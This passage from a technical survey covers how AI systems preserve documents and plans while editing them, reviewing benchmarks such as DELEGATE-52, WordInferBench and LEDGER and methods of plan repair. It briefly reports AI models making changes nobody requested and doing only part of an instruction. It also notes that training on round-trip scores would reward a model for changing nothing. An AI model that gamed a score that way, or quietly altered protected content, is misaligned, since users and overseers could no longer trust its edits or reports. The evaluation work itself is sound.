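*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for required consequences in advance. The system divides a document into units, such as paragraphs and figures, and builds a graph with four kinds of link between them: one unit may mention another by name, depend on it for its meaning, contain it, or discuss a similar topic. A language model tests for dependence by judging whether one unit would still make sense without the other.

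When a user asks for an edit, the system follows the links in both directions. Units that depend on the edited one may need to change, and the units it depends on help the AI understand it. If someone edits a theorem in section 3, for example, the graph leads to the proof in section 7, even if the two share little wording. The same approach might have helped with another of Wu and Wu's tasks. The user changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but the AI's summary still listed a flight with a 15-minute delay as on time.

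Across six models, the average consistency score was 76.5 percent with the system, up from 56.6 percent when the model received the whole document. The test somewhat favors the system because the score comes from programs that check cross-references, key terms and section numbering, and the system runs similar checks on its own edits before it finishes. Without those final checks, it still scored 71.1 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from other parts of the system. The system scored much lower, at 54 percent, when it had to move or renumber sections.

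A link in the graph shows only that a sentence might need to change, so someone still has to decide whether it does. An edit contract shouldn't allow changes to a paragraph just because it is linked. If the language model misses a link when it builds the graph, a change that the edit requires can also go unnoticed.

### Checking formatting

A rewrite can keep every word and still damage a document by changing its fonts, spacing or tables. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests formatting with 280 editing tasks based on real Word documents. Each task resets the formatting of one object, such as a heading or a picture, and asks an AI agent to restore it. The instructions come in three versions. One lists every change, another names an object to match, and the last tells the agent to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document.

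The researchers scored the target and the rest of the document separately. For the rest, a program compares the text and formatting of every object it supports with those in the correct document. A single difference is enough to fail. The first four columns of figures give the share of outputs that passed this preservation check. The last gives the share that formatted the target correctly when the agent had to infer the changes:

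| Agent | Changes listed | Object to match | Changes inferred | Average | Target correct, changes inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.2 | 91.8% | 86.4% | 92.5% | 90.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 88.6% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 29.3% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi K2.6 | 84.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% | 15.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 65.4% | 52.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% | 25.7% |
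| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 54.6% | 51.8% | 60.7% | 55.7% | 23.2% |

Even when every change was listed, the best agents altered something else in about one document in twelve. The failures included changes to the text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects, and changes to the document's structure.

When the agents had to infer the changes, GLM 5.2 had the highest preservation rate but got only a fifth of the targets right. An agent that changed nothing would have preserved 100 percent. Users want a document that passes both checks, and Ding and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Opus 4.6 got 40.7 percent of the targets right and had a preservation rate of 89.6 percent, so between 30.3 and 40.7 percent of its documents passed both. The lower figure assumes that the 10.4 percent that failed the preservation check all had correct targets.

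Text can be bold because its style is bold or because someone pressed the bold button. When Ding and colleagues' program scores a target, it uses Word to find which value applies and treats the two cases alike. This avoids false alarms over how a file stores its formatting. Wu and Wu may have had such false alarms in five documents, where the operator of one agent attributed the failures to renumbered style identifiers. A checker should still compare style names too, as WordInferBench does, because manually formatted text won't change when someone later updates the style.

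Looking at the pages is a poor substitute for reading these values. Ding and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 screenshots of documents before and after the formatting changed, and asked it to select which of 81 listed attributes differed. When it reported a change, it was right 74.0 percent of the time, but it found only 35.1 percent of the changes. It usually noticed colors and bold text, and often missed fonts, line spacing and the space between paragraphs. This was easier than checking a real edit, because the researchers had already picked out pages that differed. Screenshots can still reveal problems that a list of attributes might not, such as a table that runs off the page, so they are worth checking after comparing the files.

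## Revising a plan while keeping its commitments

A revised plan has to remain feasible and keep the commitments that other people rely on. These need separate checks, because a plan can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a traveler needs a room on an island tonight and has this plan:

1. Take the morning ferry.
2. Have lunch with a friend on the island.
3. Check in at the Harbor Hotel, which the traveler has already paid for.

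Then the ferry company cancels the morning ferry. A plan to take the afternoon ferry and stay at the Cliff Hotel would work, but the friend would eat alone and the traveler would pay for two rooms.

To check that a plan works, a program can simulate it from the current situation. Before each step it tests the step's preconditions, such as being on the island before checking in to the hotel, and afterwards it records the step's effects. One broken step can affect every step that depends on it. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) calculates how many steps need checking after one breaks, assuming every step is equally likely to break. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, the average is 5.5, including the broken step. If the ten steps form two independent chains of five, the average is 3. Some of these steps may still be fine. For example,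 a traveler who arrives late can still use the hotel but will miss lunch.

### Replanning and repair

An AI can *replan*, which means ignoring the old plan and making a new one, or it can *repair* the old plan. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two. They call a new plan *stable* if it is close to the old one, and measure the distance by counting steps:

D(p, p′) = |p \ p′| + |p′ \ p|.

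Here |p \ p′| is the number of steps in the old plan that are missing from the new one, and |p′ \ p| is the number of steps that are new. These are three ways to reach the island:

| New plan | Old steps dropped | New steps added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon ferry; Harbor Hotel | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Train, bus and ferry from another port; lunch; Harbor Hotel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Afternoon ferry; Cliff Hotel | 3 | 2 | 5 |

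A program that replans by looking for the shortest plan won't favor the Harbor Hotel over the Cliff Hotel, because both plans have two steps.

Fox and colleagues found that their repair method produced more stable plans than replanning and could also be faster. In one set of transport problems, according to figures Tewari quotes, repair changed 8.9 percent of the actions in the old plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0 percent. As little as 15 to 20 percent of an old plan survived replanning. But researchers had already proved in the 1990s that, in the worst case, reusing a plan is no more efficient than starting again.

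### Finding the closest plan that works

Fox and colleagues' method tends to stay close to the old plan but doesn't guarantee the closest one. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, describe a method that does. It turns the repair into an ordinary planning problem in which a plan's cost equals its distance from the old plan. For the island trip, it works like this:

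1. Make a free copy of each of the three old steps. Using a copy costs 0 and marks that old step as dealt with.
2. Charge 1 for any step that isn't in the old plan, such as the afternoon ferry, and for using an old step more often than the old plan did.
3. Add a "switch" that costs 0 and ends the trip itself. After the switch, the planner can only give up old steps.
4. Add a "give up" action for each old step. It costs 1 and marks the step as dealt with, but has no effect on the trip.
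5. Set the goal as a room on the island, with all three old steps dealt with.
6. Have an ordinary planner find the cheapest solution.

The free copy of the morning ferry is useless, because its precondition is that the ferry is running. The cheapest solution is:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Take the afternoon ferry | 1 |
| Check in at the Harbor Hotel | 0 |
| Switch | 0 |
| Give up the morning ferry | 1 |
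| Give up lunch | 1 |
| Total | 3 |

The total matches the distance in the earlier table. Saetti and Scala prove that this always holds for the best solution, so a planner that finds the plan with the lowest total has also found the closest one.

Saetti and Scala tested the method on problems from a 2018 planning competition, after changing each starting situation with one, two or five random actions. With one standard planner, the method solved 234 of 318 problems within half an hour, while planning from scratch solved 125. With a stronger planner, the method solved 229 and planning from scratch solved 243. They suspect that the stronger planner was slow to process the longer problem descriptions their method produces.

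The method guarantees the closest plan only if the planner finds an optimal solution. On one set of problems with very long plans, a planner that accepts suboptimal solutions produced plans that differed from the old plan by an average of 1,160 steps with the method, compared with 605 steps when planning from scratch. Anyone who needs the closest plan should therefore check that the planner has proved its answer optimal.

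### Paid bookings and promises

The closest plan for the island trip leaves out lunch with the friend. Counting steps gives a broken promise no more weight than an extra bus ride. It also ignores order, so swapping the visits to two clients gives a distance of 0, even if both clients expect the visits at set times.

Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, give an example where the closer plan disrupts somebody else. One company plans to drive a package to a city in a van. A second company plans to use the same van afterwards to reach a village, on a road that trucks can't use. The first company's driver then becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. A replacement driver can fetch the van or take a truck that is already there:

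| Repair | Old steps dropped | New steps added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the truck | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fetch the van | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The truck plan is closer, but the second company finds a truck where it expected the van and loses 368 of the plan's time units. All five old steps count as dropped in both plans because each step names the driver, and changing one name makes it a different step.

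Babli and colleagues propose comparing the people, vehicles and other resources in each step instead. A new step gets full credit for using the same resource as the most similar old step, and half credit for using a different one of the same type. By this measure, the van plan is closer to the original, with a distance of 0.40 compared with 0.57. The AI doesn't need to know who is relying on the van, which helps when companies share little information, but it may also put effort into keeping a van that nobody else is relying on.

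If the AI knows about the commitments, it can weight each one by setting a penalty for breaking it. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* describes commitments as arising when others build their plans on the original plan, when time or cost is limited, or when someone has already paid to set something up. It represents them as *soft goals*, which a new plan may miss at a penalty, because making them all compulsory could leave no possible plan. Its experiments gave every commitment the same penalty, but the penalties can differ.

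Suppose giving up the lunch or the Harbor Hotel now costs 5, and every other change still costs 1:

| New plan | Plain distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon ferry; Harbor Hotel | 3 | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 |
| Train, bus and ferry from another port; lunch; Harbor Hotel | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Afternoon ferry; Cliff Hotel | 5 | 1 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 13 |

The longer route is now best. In Saetti and Scala's method, this only requires changing the cost of two "give up" actions. Any weight above 2 for the lunch gives the same answer, so the exact weight matters little here. But the AI can't work out the weight from the plan. If the friend would be just as happy with dinner, the afternoon ferry may be the better choice.

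Tewari also assigns a cost to change, to decide when a worse repaired plan is worth keeping. Suppose a fresh plan would save 60 compared with the repaired plan, after counting the cost of producing each, but its distance from the old plan is 8, while the repaired plan's is 2. The repaired plan is better if each unit of distance costs other people more than 60 / (8 − 2) = 10. In Tewari's model, as AI makes fresh plans almost free to produce, this cost to others becomes the only reason to keep an old one. An AI that ignores the cost will therefore tend to replan after every small disruption. Tewari assigns the same cost to every unit of change, so this model also needs weights if some changes matter more than others.

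### An experiment with disrupted trips

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared three ways of revising travel itineraries. In 500 cases, one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. A valid itinerary was still possible in 375 of these. In the other 125, the traveler required a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to say that the request couldn't be met. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all had a solution.

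The researchers divided each itinerary into *slots*, such as the flight for a route, the hotel in a city or the attractions on a day. Their preservation rate is the share of the original slots that stay the same, averaged over successful repairs. The three methods were:

- LLM-Z3 replans. A language model extracts the traveler's requirements, and the solver Z3 looks for an itinerary that meets them.
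- IPyHOPPER repairs the plan without a language model. It treats a trip as a tree of tasks, so "stay in Rome" might contain "find a room".
- The AI local editor has a language model add, replace or delete items in the existing itinerary.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes IPyHOPPER, a plan repair algorithm. When a step fails, IPyHOPPER looks for another way to do the smallest task that contains the step. It moves up to a larger task only if every option fails. After finding a repair, it simulates the rest of the plan, and if a later step fails, it starts another repair there.

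The local editor is based on *iTIMO*, a dataset by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026). They had a language model spoil real itineraries with a single change, such as replacing a popular sight with an obscure one. The task is to restore the original. Yuan and colleagues adapted this to disruptions and allowed the editor several corrections.

| Method | Model | Success, one disruption | Correct refusals | Slots kept | Success, several disruptions | Slots kept |
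|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Z3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 100% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| LLM-Z3 | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 98.4% | 65% | 84.0% | 57% |
| LLM-Z3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 68.0% | 65% | 85.5% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | None | 96.8% | 100% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editor | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 100% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |
| Local editor | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 100% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |
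| Local editor | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 48.0% | 92% | 67.0% | 86% |

When there was one disruption, LLM-Z3 with Gemini succeeded in 485 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484, so their success rates were effectively equal. But LLM-Z3 averaged 6.6 changes per repair, while IPyHOPPER made one. The gap was almost the same on the 346 itineraries that both repaired, so it doesn't come from one method handling easier trips.

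The comparison is somewhat unfair because LLM-Z3 had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary. It never used that itinerary and still kept 65 percent of the slots, perhaps because the request itself rules out many alternatives. The result shows what can happen without such an instruction, so it doesn't show that a solver would be bad at preservation. Saetti and Scala's results suggest that a planner can preserve a plan well when distance from the old plan is part of the problem.

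The 93 percent is also about as high as any method could score, since the unavailable item always has to be removed. IPyHOPPER's successful repairs made exactly one change per disruption, even when there were several. Of its 178 successes with several disruptions, 137 had two and 41 had three, so one change per disruption gives an average of 2.23 changes, which matches the figure Yuan and colleagues report. None of these repairs forced a further change to the plan, such as moving a museum visit because the new flight lands later, so the study provides little evidence of how well IPyHOPPER handles such changes.

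Trips with several disruptions were hardest for the local editor. With Gemini, it repaired 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. The two groups contained different trips, so the extra disruption may not be the only cause of the drop. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds but hit the five-minute limit on 12 of the 200 trips.

The refusals show why a single success rate can mislead. With DeepSeek, LLM-Z3 repaired 338 of the 375 trips that had a solution, while the local editor repaired 318. But the editor had the higher overall score because it correctly refused all 125 impossible requests, while LLM-Z3 refused only 85. The impossible requests were all of one kind, and other conflicts could be harder to recognize.

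The preservation rate has the same weakness as counting steps. A nonrefundable flight and a free walk in a park each count as one slot, so a method could keep 93 percent of an itinerary and lose the only booking the traveler cared about.

### A procedure for revising a plan

An edit contract for a plan can combine these methods in four steps:

1. **Fix the hard commitments.** Ask which bookings and promises the new plan must keep, and make them conditions instead of giving them large weights. With a weight of 5, the planner would still drop the lunch if keeping it took seven new steps instead of three.
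2. **Check feasibility.** Remove whatever is no longer available and simulate each candidate plan from the current situation. Reject any plan that fails at some step, misses the goal or breaks a hard commitment, however close it is to the old one.
3. **Minimize the weighted changes.** Among the remaining plans, choose the one with the lowest weighted distance, and list what it drops so that the traveler can tell anyone affected.
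4. **Report when both cannot be met.** If no plan works and keeps every hard commitment, the AI shouldn't quietly drop one.

A useful report names the smallest set of conflicting requirements and the smallest change that would resolve the conflict. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers have well-established methods for finding both, and applies them to robots. Suppose the traveler can spend at most 50, and the only route that arrives in time for lunch costs 80. The AI can report that the lunch and the budget conflict, and that the traveler must either move the lunch or spend another 30. If the AI ran out of time while searching, it should say so instead, because a workable plan may still exist.

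## What happens over many edits in a row

A check that compares each rewrite only with the version just before it can miss errors from earlier edits. Suppose a landlord asks an AI to raise the rent in a lease, and the AI also changes "one cat" to "one pet". If the landlord doesn't notice, the next edit starts from "one pet", and every later check will treat it as wording to preserve. Comparing the latest lease with the first would reveal the change, but after twenty edits it would be one difference among many, most of them requested.

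In a *round-trip test*, an AI makes a change and is then told to reverse it, and a checker compares the result with the original. Reversing the change removes the requested differences, so the two versions match if both steps went well, and nobody has to write a correct version of the edited document. Raising the rent and lowering it again, which exposed the method that deletes the pet rule, was a small round-trip test.

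### Splitting and merging a ledger

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a large benchmark on this idea. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit organization. The AI first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files into one ledger in date order. Here is a much shorter ledger:

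```text
3 May   Travel   40
4 May   Food     25
4 May   Travel   60
5 May   Food     15
```

If the AI leaves the 60 out of the travel file, the merged ledger will have only three entries. Such tests need careful design. Two entries are dated 4 May, so even a perfect AI couldn't tell from the dates which came first and could merge them in the wrong order. For such cases, the researchers have the AI record the original order during the first step.

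Let *s* be the original document and ŝₙ the document after *n* round trips. A function called sim compares two documents and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are equivalent. The *reconstruction score* after *k* interactions is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2}).

An interaction is one instruction and the AI's response, so a round trip takes two interactions. RS@20 therefore compares the original document with the version after ten round trips. Because the comparison is always with the original, an early error keeps lowering the score unless a later step undoes it.

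### Scoring 52 kinds of document

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and Python code. It has 310 real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). Each comes with several reversible edits and some *distractors*, which are unneeded documents on a related topic.

Laban and colleagues wrote a parser and a scoring function for each domain. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and the tips for 20 percent. A recipe that lost all its tips and nothing else would score 0.8. Because of normalization, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 grams can lower it sharply. The paper's main finding is that the best models corrupt an average of 25 percent of document content. This figure refers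 to 25 points on a weighted scale, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

Writing 52 parsers takes a lot of work, so the researchers also tried general-purpose measures on 9,851 of the results. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, agreed with the parsers best, but its scores explained only about 22 percent of the variance in theirs when the rewrite was about as long as the original. The paper's figure of at most 25 percent for such measures applies only to these harder cases. Over the whole sample, which included nearly empty documents that any method can recognize as bad, the judge's correlation with the parsers was 0.634, or about 40 percent of the variance.

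The AI judges tended to score damaged documents highly because those documents looked like the originals. This fits Kaliutau's finding that judges often overlook an altered claim inside a broader rewrite. A low correlation could also come from mistakes in the parsers, but the researchers tested each parser by deleting parts of a document. For example, if two of ten parts were missing, the score could be no higher than 0.8.

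### Scores after 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten round trips per document. The average final score ranged from 10.0 to 80.9 percent. These are some of the results:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
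| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip, but their scores were nearly 16 points apart after ten. A short test can therefore be a poor way to choose a model for a long series of edits.

Python was the main exception. The researchers call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. By that measure, 17 of the 19 models were ready for Python, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 domains. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents with repetitive structure lost less than ordinary prose. An AI's success with code is therefore weak evidence that it can maintain a recipe collection or an earnings statement.

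Longer documents and distractors both made the losses worse, and their effects grew over time. These are the scores for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Document of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |
| Main test, without distractors | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Main test, with distractors | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The distractors made a difference of 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten. Removing unneeded files before a long job is an easy precaution, though a short trial might suggest it isn't worth the trouble. The experiment on length covered only five domains, all with documents made up of lists of entries, so the effect could differ for continuous prose.

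### A few large failures

Average scores fall smoothly, but the scores of individual documents usually don't. Laban and colleagues define a *critical failure* as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures account for about 80 percent of the points GPT-5.4 lost, and a larger share for the other models. By the end of the test, 38.1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2 percent of GPT-5.4's had at least one critical failure.

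So a user who stops checking because the first few edits were perfect could easily miss the later edit that damages the text. Checking after every edit would be much safer, even if the check could detect only large failures. But a small change to the text can also cause a large drop in the score, because the parsers give great weight to details such as the amount of butter.

The kind of error also depends on the model. The researchers estimated that missing elements, such as ledger entries, accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attributed the rest to elements that were present but wrong. Counting the parts of a document, as Indukuri and Agrawal's system does for résumés, would therefore miss most of what the Claude models got wrong.

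### Do the losses multiply?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 percent after one round trip. If every round trip preserved 96.8 percent of what was left, the score after ten would be

0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72,

or 72 percent. The actual score was 80.9 percent. All 19 models finished above the figure that this calculation gives. For Claude Opus 4.6 it gives 55 percent, compared with an actual 73.1.

One likely reason is that most runs had to reuse some edits to reach ten round trips, since the documents have about seven edits each on average. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 66.9 percent after ten round trips with varied edits, but 87.1 percent when it repeated the same edit ten times. An edit seems to do less damage when it is repeated.

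Repetition can't fully explain why the losses shrank, because they began to shrink before most documents had run out of new edits. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percent in the first round trip and 4.0 percent of what remained in the fourth.

Averaging over different documents may explain some of the rest. Suppose three quarters of the documents never lose anything, and the others keep 87.2 percent of what is left on every round trip. The average after one round trip is

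0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.872 = 0.968,

the same as Gemini's. After ten, it is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.872¹⁰ ≈ 0.81,

which is almost exactly Gemini's final score. In this example, the losses in each vulnerable document multiply just as the simple calculation assumes. The average falls more slowly because most of the damage happens to the same documents. The real pattern is messier, but the critical failures show that losses are indeed very uneven.

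The gap between 72 and 80.9 percent therefore suggests that multiplying the result of a short series of edits is a poor way to predict the result of a long one. It doesn't show that a model becomes more careful over time, or that a damaged document can't be damaged further. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions for four GPT models, all four continued to lose content. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 percent after 20 interactions to 58.7 percent after 100, even though it was repeating edits it had already made many times.

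### What a round trip can hide

A round trip produces one score for two steps, so the score can't show which step caused a loss. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 percent after one round trip. Each step may have kept about 97.1 percent (0.971 × 0.971 ≈ 0.943), or the first step may have been perfect and the inverse may have caused all the damage. The difference matters to someone who only wants to split a ledger, because they won't run the inverse.

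Laban and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wrote the inverse instructions as realistic requests too, and people do ask for files to be merged as well as split, so it is reasonable to count both steps as delegated work. But the scores don't measure how well a model performs either step alone. To address this, Wu and Wu suggest that a future version of their own benchmark separately score the first step, a step that starts from a correct reference version, and the whole chain. They haven't tested this, and it would require correct intermediate versions, which round trips are meant to make unnecessary.

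Errors can also cancel out. One ledger task is to convert the amounts to euros. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.90 euros but the AI uses a rate of 0.80 in both directions. A 100-dollar expense becomes 80 euros and then 100 dollars again. The round trip gets full marks, although every amount in the euro version was wrong.

Translators have long known about this problem. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, describes early research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" still produced the exact idiom when translated back into English. Oksanen also trained a small model to translate farm machinery manuals back into English, then gave it translations with planted errors. Training raised the model's scores for translation quality, but its output hid many errors that the untrained model's output had left visible, especially where "must" had become "should" or "may".

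Laban and colleagues argue that errors are unlikely to cancel out because language models don't make systematically opposite mistakes. They also inspected documents with low scores and found real damage. But errors that cancel out produce high scores, so inspecting low-scoring documents can't show how common such errors are. Oksanen's result may exaggerate the danger for DELEGATE-52, because the translator had learned from manuals that shared much of their wording with the test manuals. Checking the intermediate version directly would still be wise for a task such as currency conversion.

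A model that changes nothing also scores 100 percent on this test. To see how often models did not attempt the task, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 steps. It judged that the model had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8 percent of them. Only 3.0 percent of the outputs were unchanged, empty or unrelated.

Partial attempts are a bigger concern because they may make the published scores somewhat too high. In 16.7 percent of the steps, the model did only some of what the instruction asked, and a smaller change is probably easier to reverse. Using the same scores to train a model would be riskier still, since the model would earn the highest reward by changing nothing. Laban and colleagues recommend also rewarding the model for following the instruction.

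Finally, a round trip needs an edit with an exact inverse, so it can't test a request to delete a section or make a recipe more appealing. A small experiment with photographs shows the problem. The best of nine image models finished at only 30 percent. In one task, the models were asked for autumn leaves and then, as the inverse, for a "more spring-like green". Even an excellent image editor couldn't recover the original green from that instruction, so some of the loss comes from the test.

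### Whether better tools would help

In the main test, the models had to write out every edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a simple *harness*, software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. With the harness, scores after 20 interactions averaged 6 points lower. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 percent with the harness and 71.5 without it, and GPT-4.1 scored 40.4 with it and 49.5 without.

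This is surprising, because the harness showed the models only the names of the files, so they could ignore the distractors. But its tools could only read, overwrite or delete a whole file, or run a Python program. It had no dedicated tool for replacing a single passage, and even GPT-5.4 edited by writing files itself, without running code, about half the time. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* also attributes many unrequested code changes to overwriting whole files. The experiment shows that giving a model some tools isn't enough, but it didn't test a harness designed for careful editing.

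Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to discussion of the paper, makes the same point. Microsoft, where all three researchers work, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users complete their tasks or are satisfied. Microsoft adds that production systems can reduce the losses with specialized tools and repeated verification, but gives no measurements.

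Slide editing provides some evidence for this. *EditPPT* (2026) describes a system that assigns each request to one of five specialized agents and checks the result. When a single agent with all 37 tools replaced the specialists, the number of wrongly modified slides rose from 9 to 98. Turning off the checks lowered the preservation score by 2.1 points. Both changes also reduced the share of tasks that succeeded, so the original design didn't protect slides by completing fewer requests. These tests didn't use DELEGATE-52's long series of edits, so they can't show how much of the loss it found over 20 interactions a better harness would prevent. A check before each save could at least stop some errors from carrying over into the version that the next edit starts from.

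The best models of late 2026 are also considerably stronger than the newest version of GPT in the test, which dates from March 2026. Final scores rose from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. DELEGATE-52 is therefore better evidence of how losses build up than of how much a current model would lose.

### Edits that are supposed to last

Users don't reverse most of their edits. Once a user accepts a requested change, later edits should preserve it along with the other protected parts. A round trip can't test this because it undoes each change before the next one begins.

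Wang and colleagues' evaluation of LEDGER includes a more realistic test, which uses series of three to five edits that build on one another. In one series, the AI adds a definition to section 2 of a document, uses it in an example in section 3, and refers to both in section 5. The test scores whether the document remains consistent. This is useful, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a changed number in an unrelated paragraph.

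Agents can lose track of a document even within one task. *DocOps* (2026) reports cases in which an agent made plausible edits to individual pages of a PDF, but the finished file contained outdated or misplaced parts. The agent hadn't updated its plan of the whole document after each edit.

When several agents take turns, one may also undo another's work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) measures how many of the lines the first agent added to a program remain at the end. It counts an *overwrite* when an agent removes at least half of the lines that the previous agent has just added. Both measures compare text, so a harmless rewrite that does the same job can count as lost work.

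The researchers expected fewer reversals if agents could see the history of earlier edits, but there were more. Agents often mistook the previous agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task, when it met a separate requirement. A record of what changed evidently isn't enough without the reasons for the changes. An edit contract for the next change should therefore list the earlier requests that must still hold, such as "the rent is 1,350", along with the protected parts of the original.

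## Blocking unauthorized changes before they are saved

Checking each edit before saving it keeps damage out of the version the next edit starts from. The amount to check depends partly on the form in which the AI returns the edit.

### Whole files, patches and named operations

An AI can return the whole file, a *patch* that gives only the changes, or named operations on a structure, such as "replace the rent":

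| What the AI returns | What stays the same automatically | Collateral changes that are still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Nothing | Any part of the file changes, or a co-author's newer work disappears |
| Patch | Text outside the replaced passages | The patch changes the wrong passage, or the new text alters more than it should |
| Named operations | Every part the operations don't name | The new content is wrong, or a name refers to a different part than the AI intended |

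When an AI rewrites a whole file, an error far from the requested change is easy to miss. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a scientific paper with a wrong accuracy figure. A rewrite corrects the figure but also changes "12 layers" to "16 layers" in another section, and the paper still compiles. Yang scripted this mistake to test a safeguard, so the example doesn't show how often models make it.

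An AI that saves a whole file can also erase someone else's work. Suppose an AI reads a paper, a co-author revises one section, and the AI then saves its older copy with a new title. The co-author's revision is lost, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the paper still compiles and has the title the user wanted. Software can prevent this by refusing to save if the file has changed since the AI read it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes tools that do this and also refuse to overwrite a file the AI has read only in part.

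A patch changes part of a file without regenerating the rest. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that independently developed agents have converged on patches that quote the exact old text and give its replacement. The software then has to find the right place to make the change. If a lease charges 50 for a lost key and 50 for a missed appointment, a patch that replaces "50" could change the wrong fee. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) put 97 correct edits into this format and applied them with a tool that changes the first match. Eleven went wrong, all because the old text occurred more than once.

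A stricter tool rejects a patch unless the old text occurs exactly once. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 75 percent of a small model's patches applied with such a tool. Rejected patches are inconvenient, but they don't damage the text.

Line numbers avoid the ambiguity but are easy to get wrong. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to use several formats. It solved at most 37.7 percent of editing tasks with line-numbered patches, compared with 54.4 percent when patches quoted the surrounding text and 57.1 percent when it returned all the code. The numbered patches almost always applied, but they often damaged the code.

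*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) describes a tool that gives each line the AI reads a short tag computed from the line's content. The AI refers to lines by number and tag when it edits. If a line has changed since the AI read it, its tag usually no longer matches and the tool rejects the edit. The tags have only two or three characters, so a changed line occasionally keeps its old tag by chance. A full hash of the file detects changes more reliably.

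Named operations suit files with a clear structure. JSON Patch, a standard format for editing JSON files, gives each operation a type and a path, and usually a value:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/rent", "value": 1200},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/rent", "value": 1350}
]
```

The first operation stops the edit if the rent isn't 1,200, and the second changes the rent. Neither can affect the pet rule. But positions in a list can shift between operations. Suppose a lease has rules on pets, subletting and smoking, in that order. If the AI deletes the first rule and then edits the second, intending to change the one on subletting, it will change the one on smoking instead.

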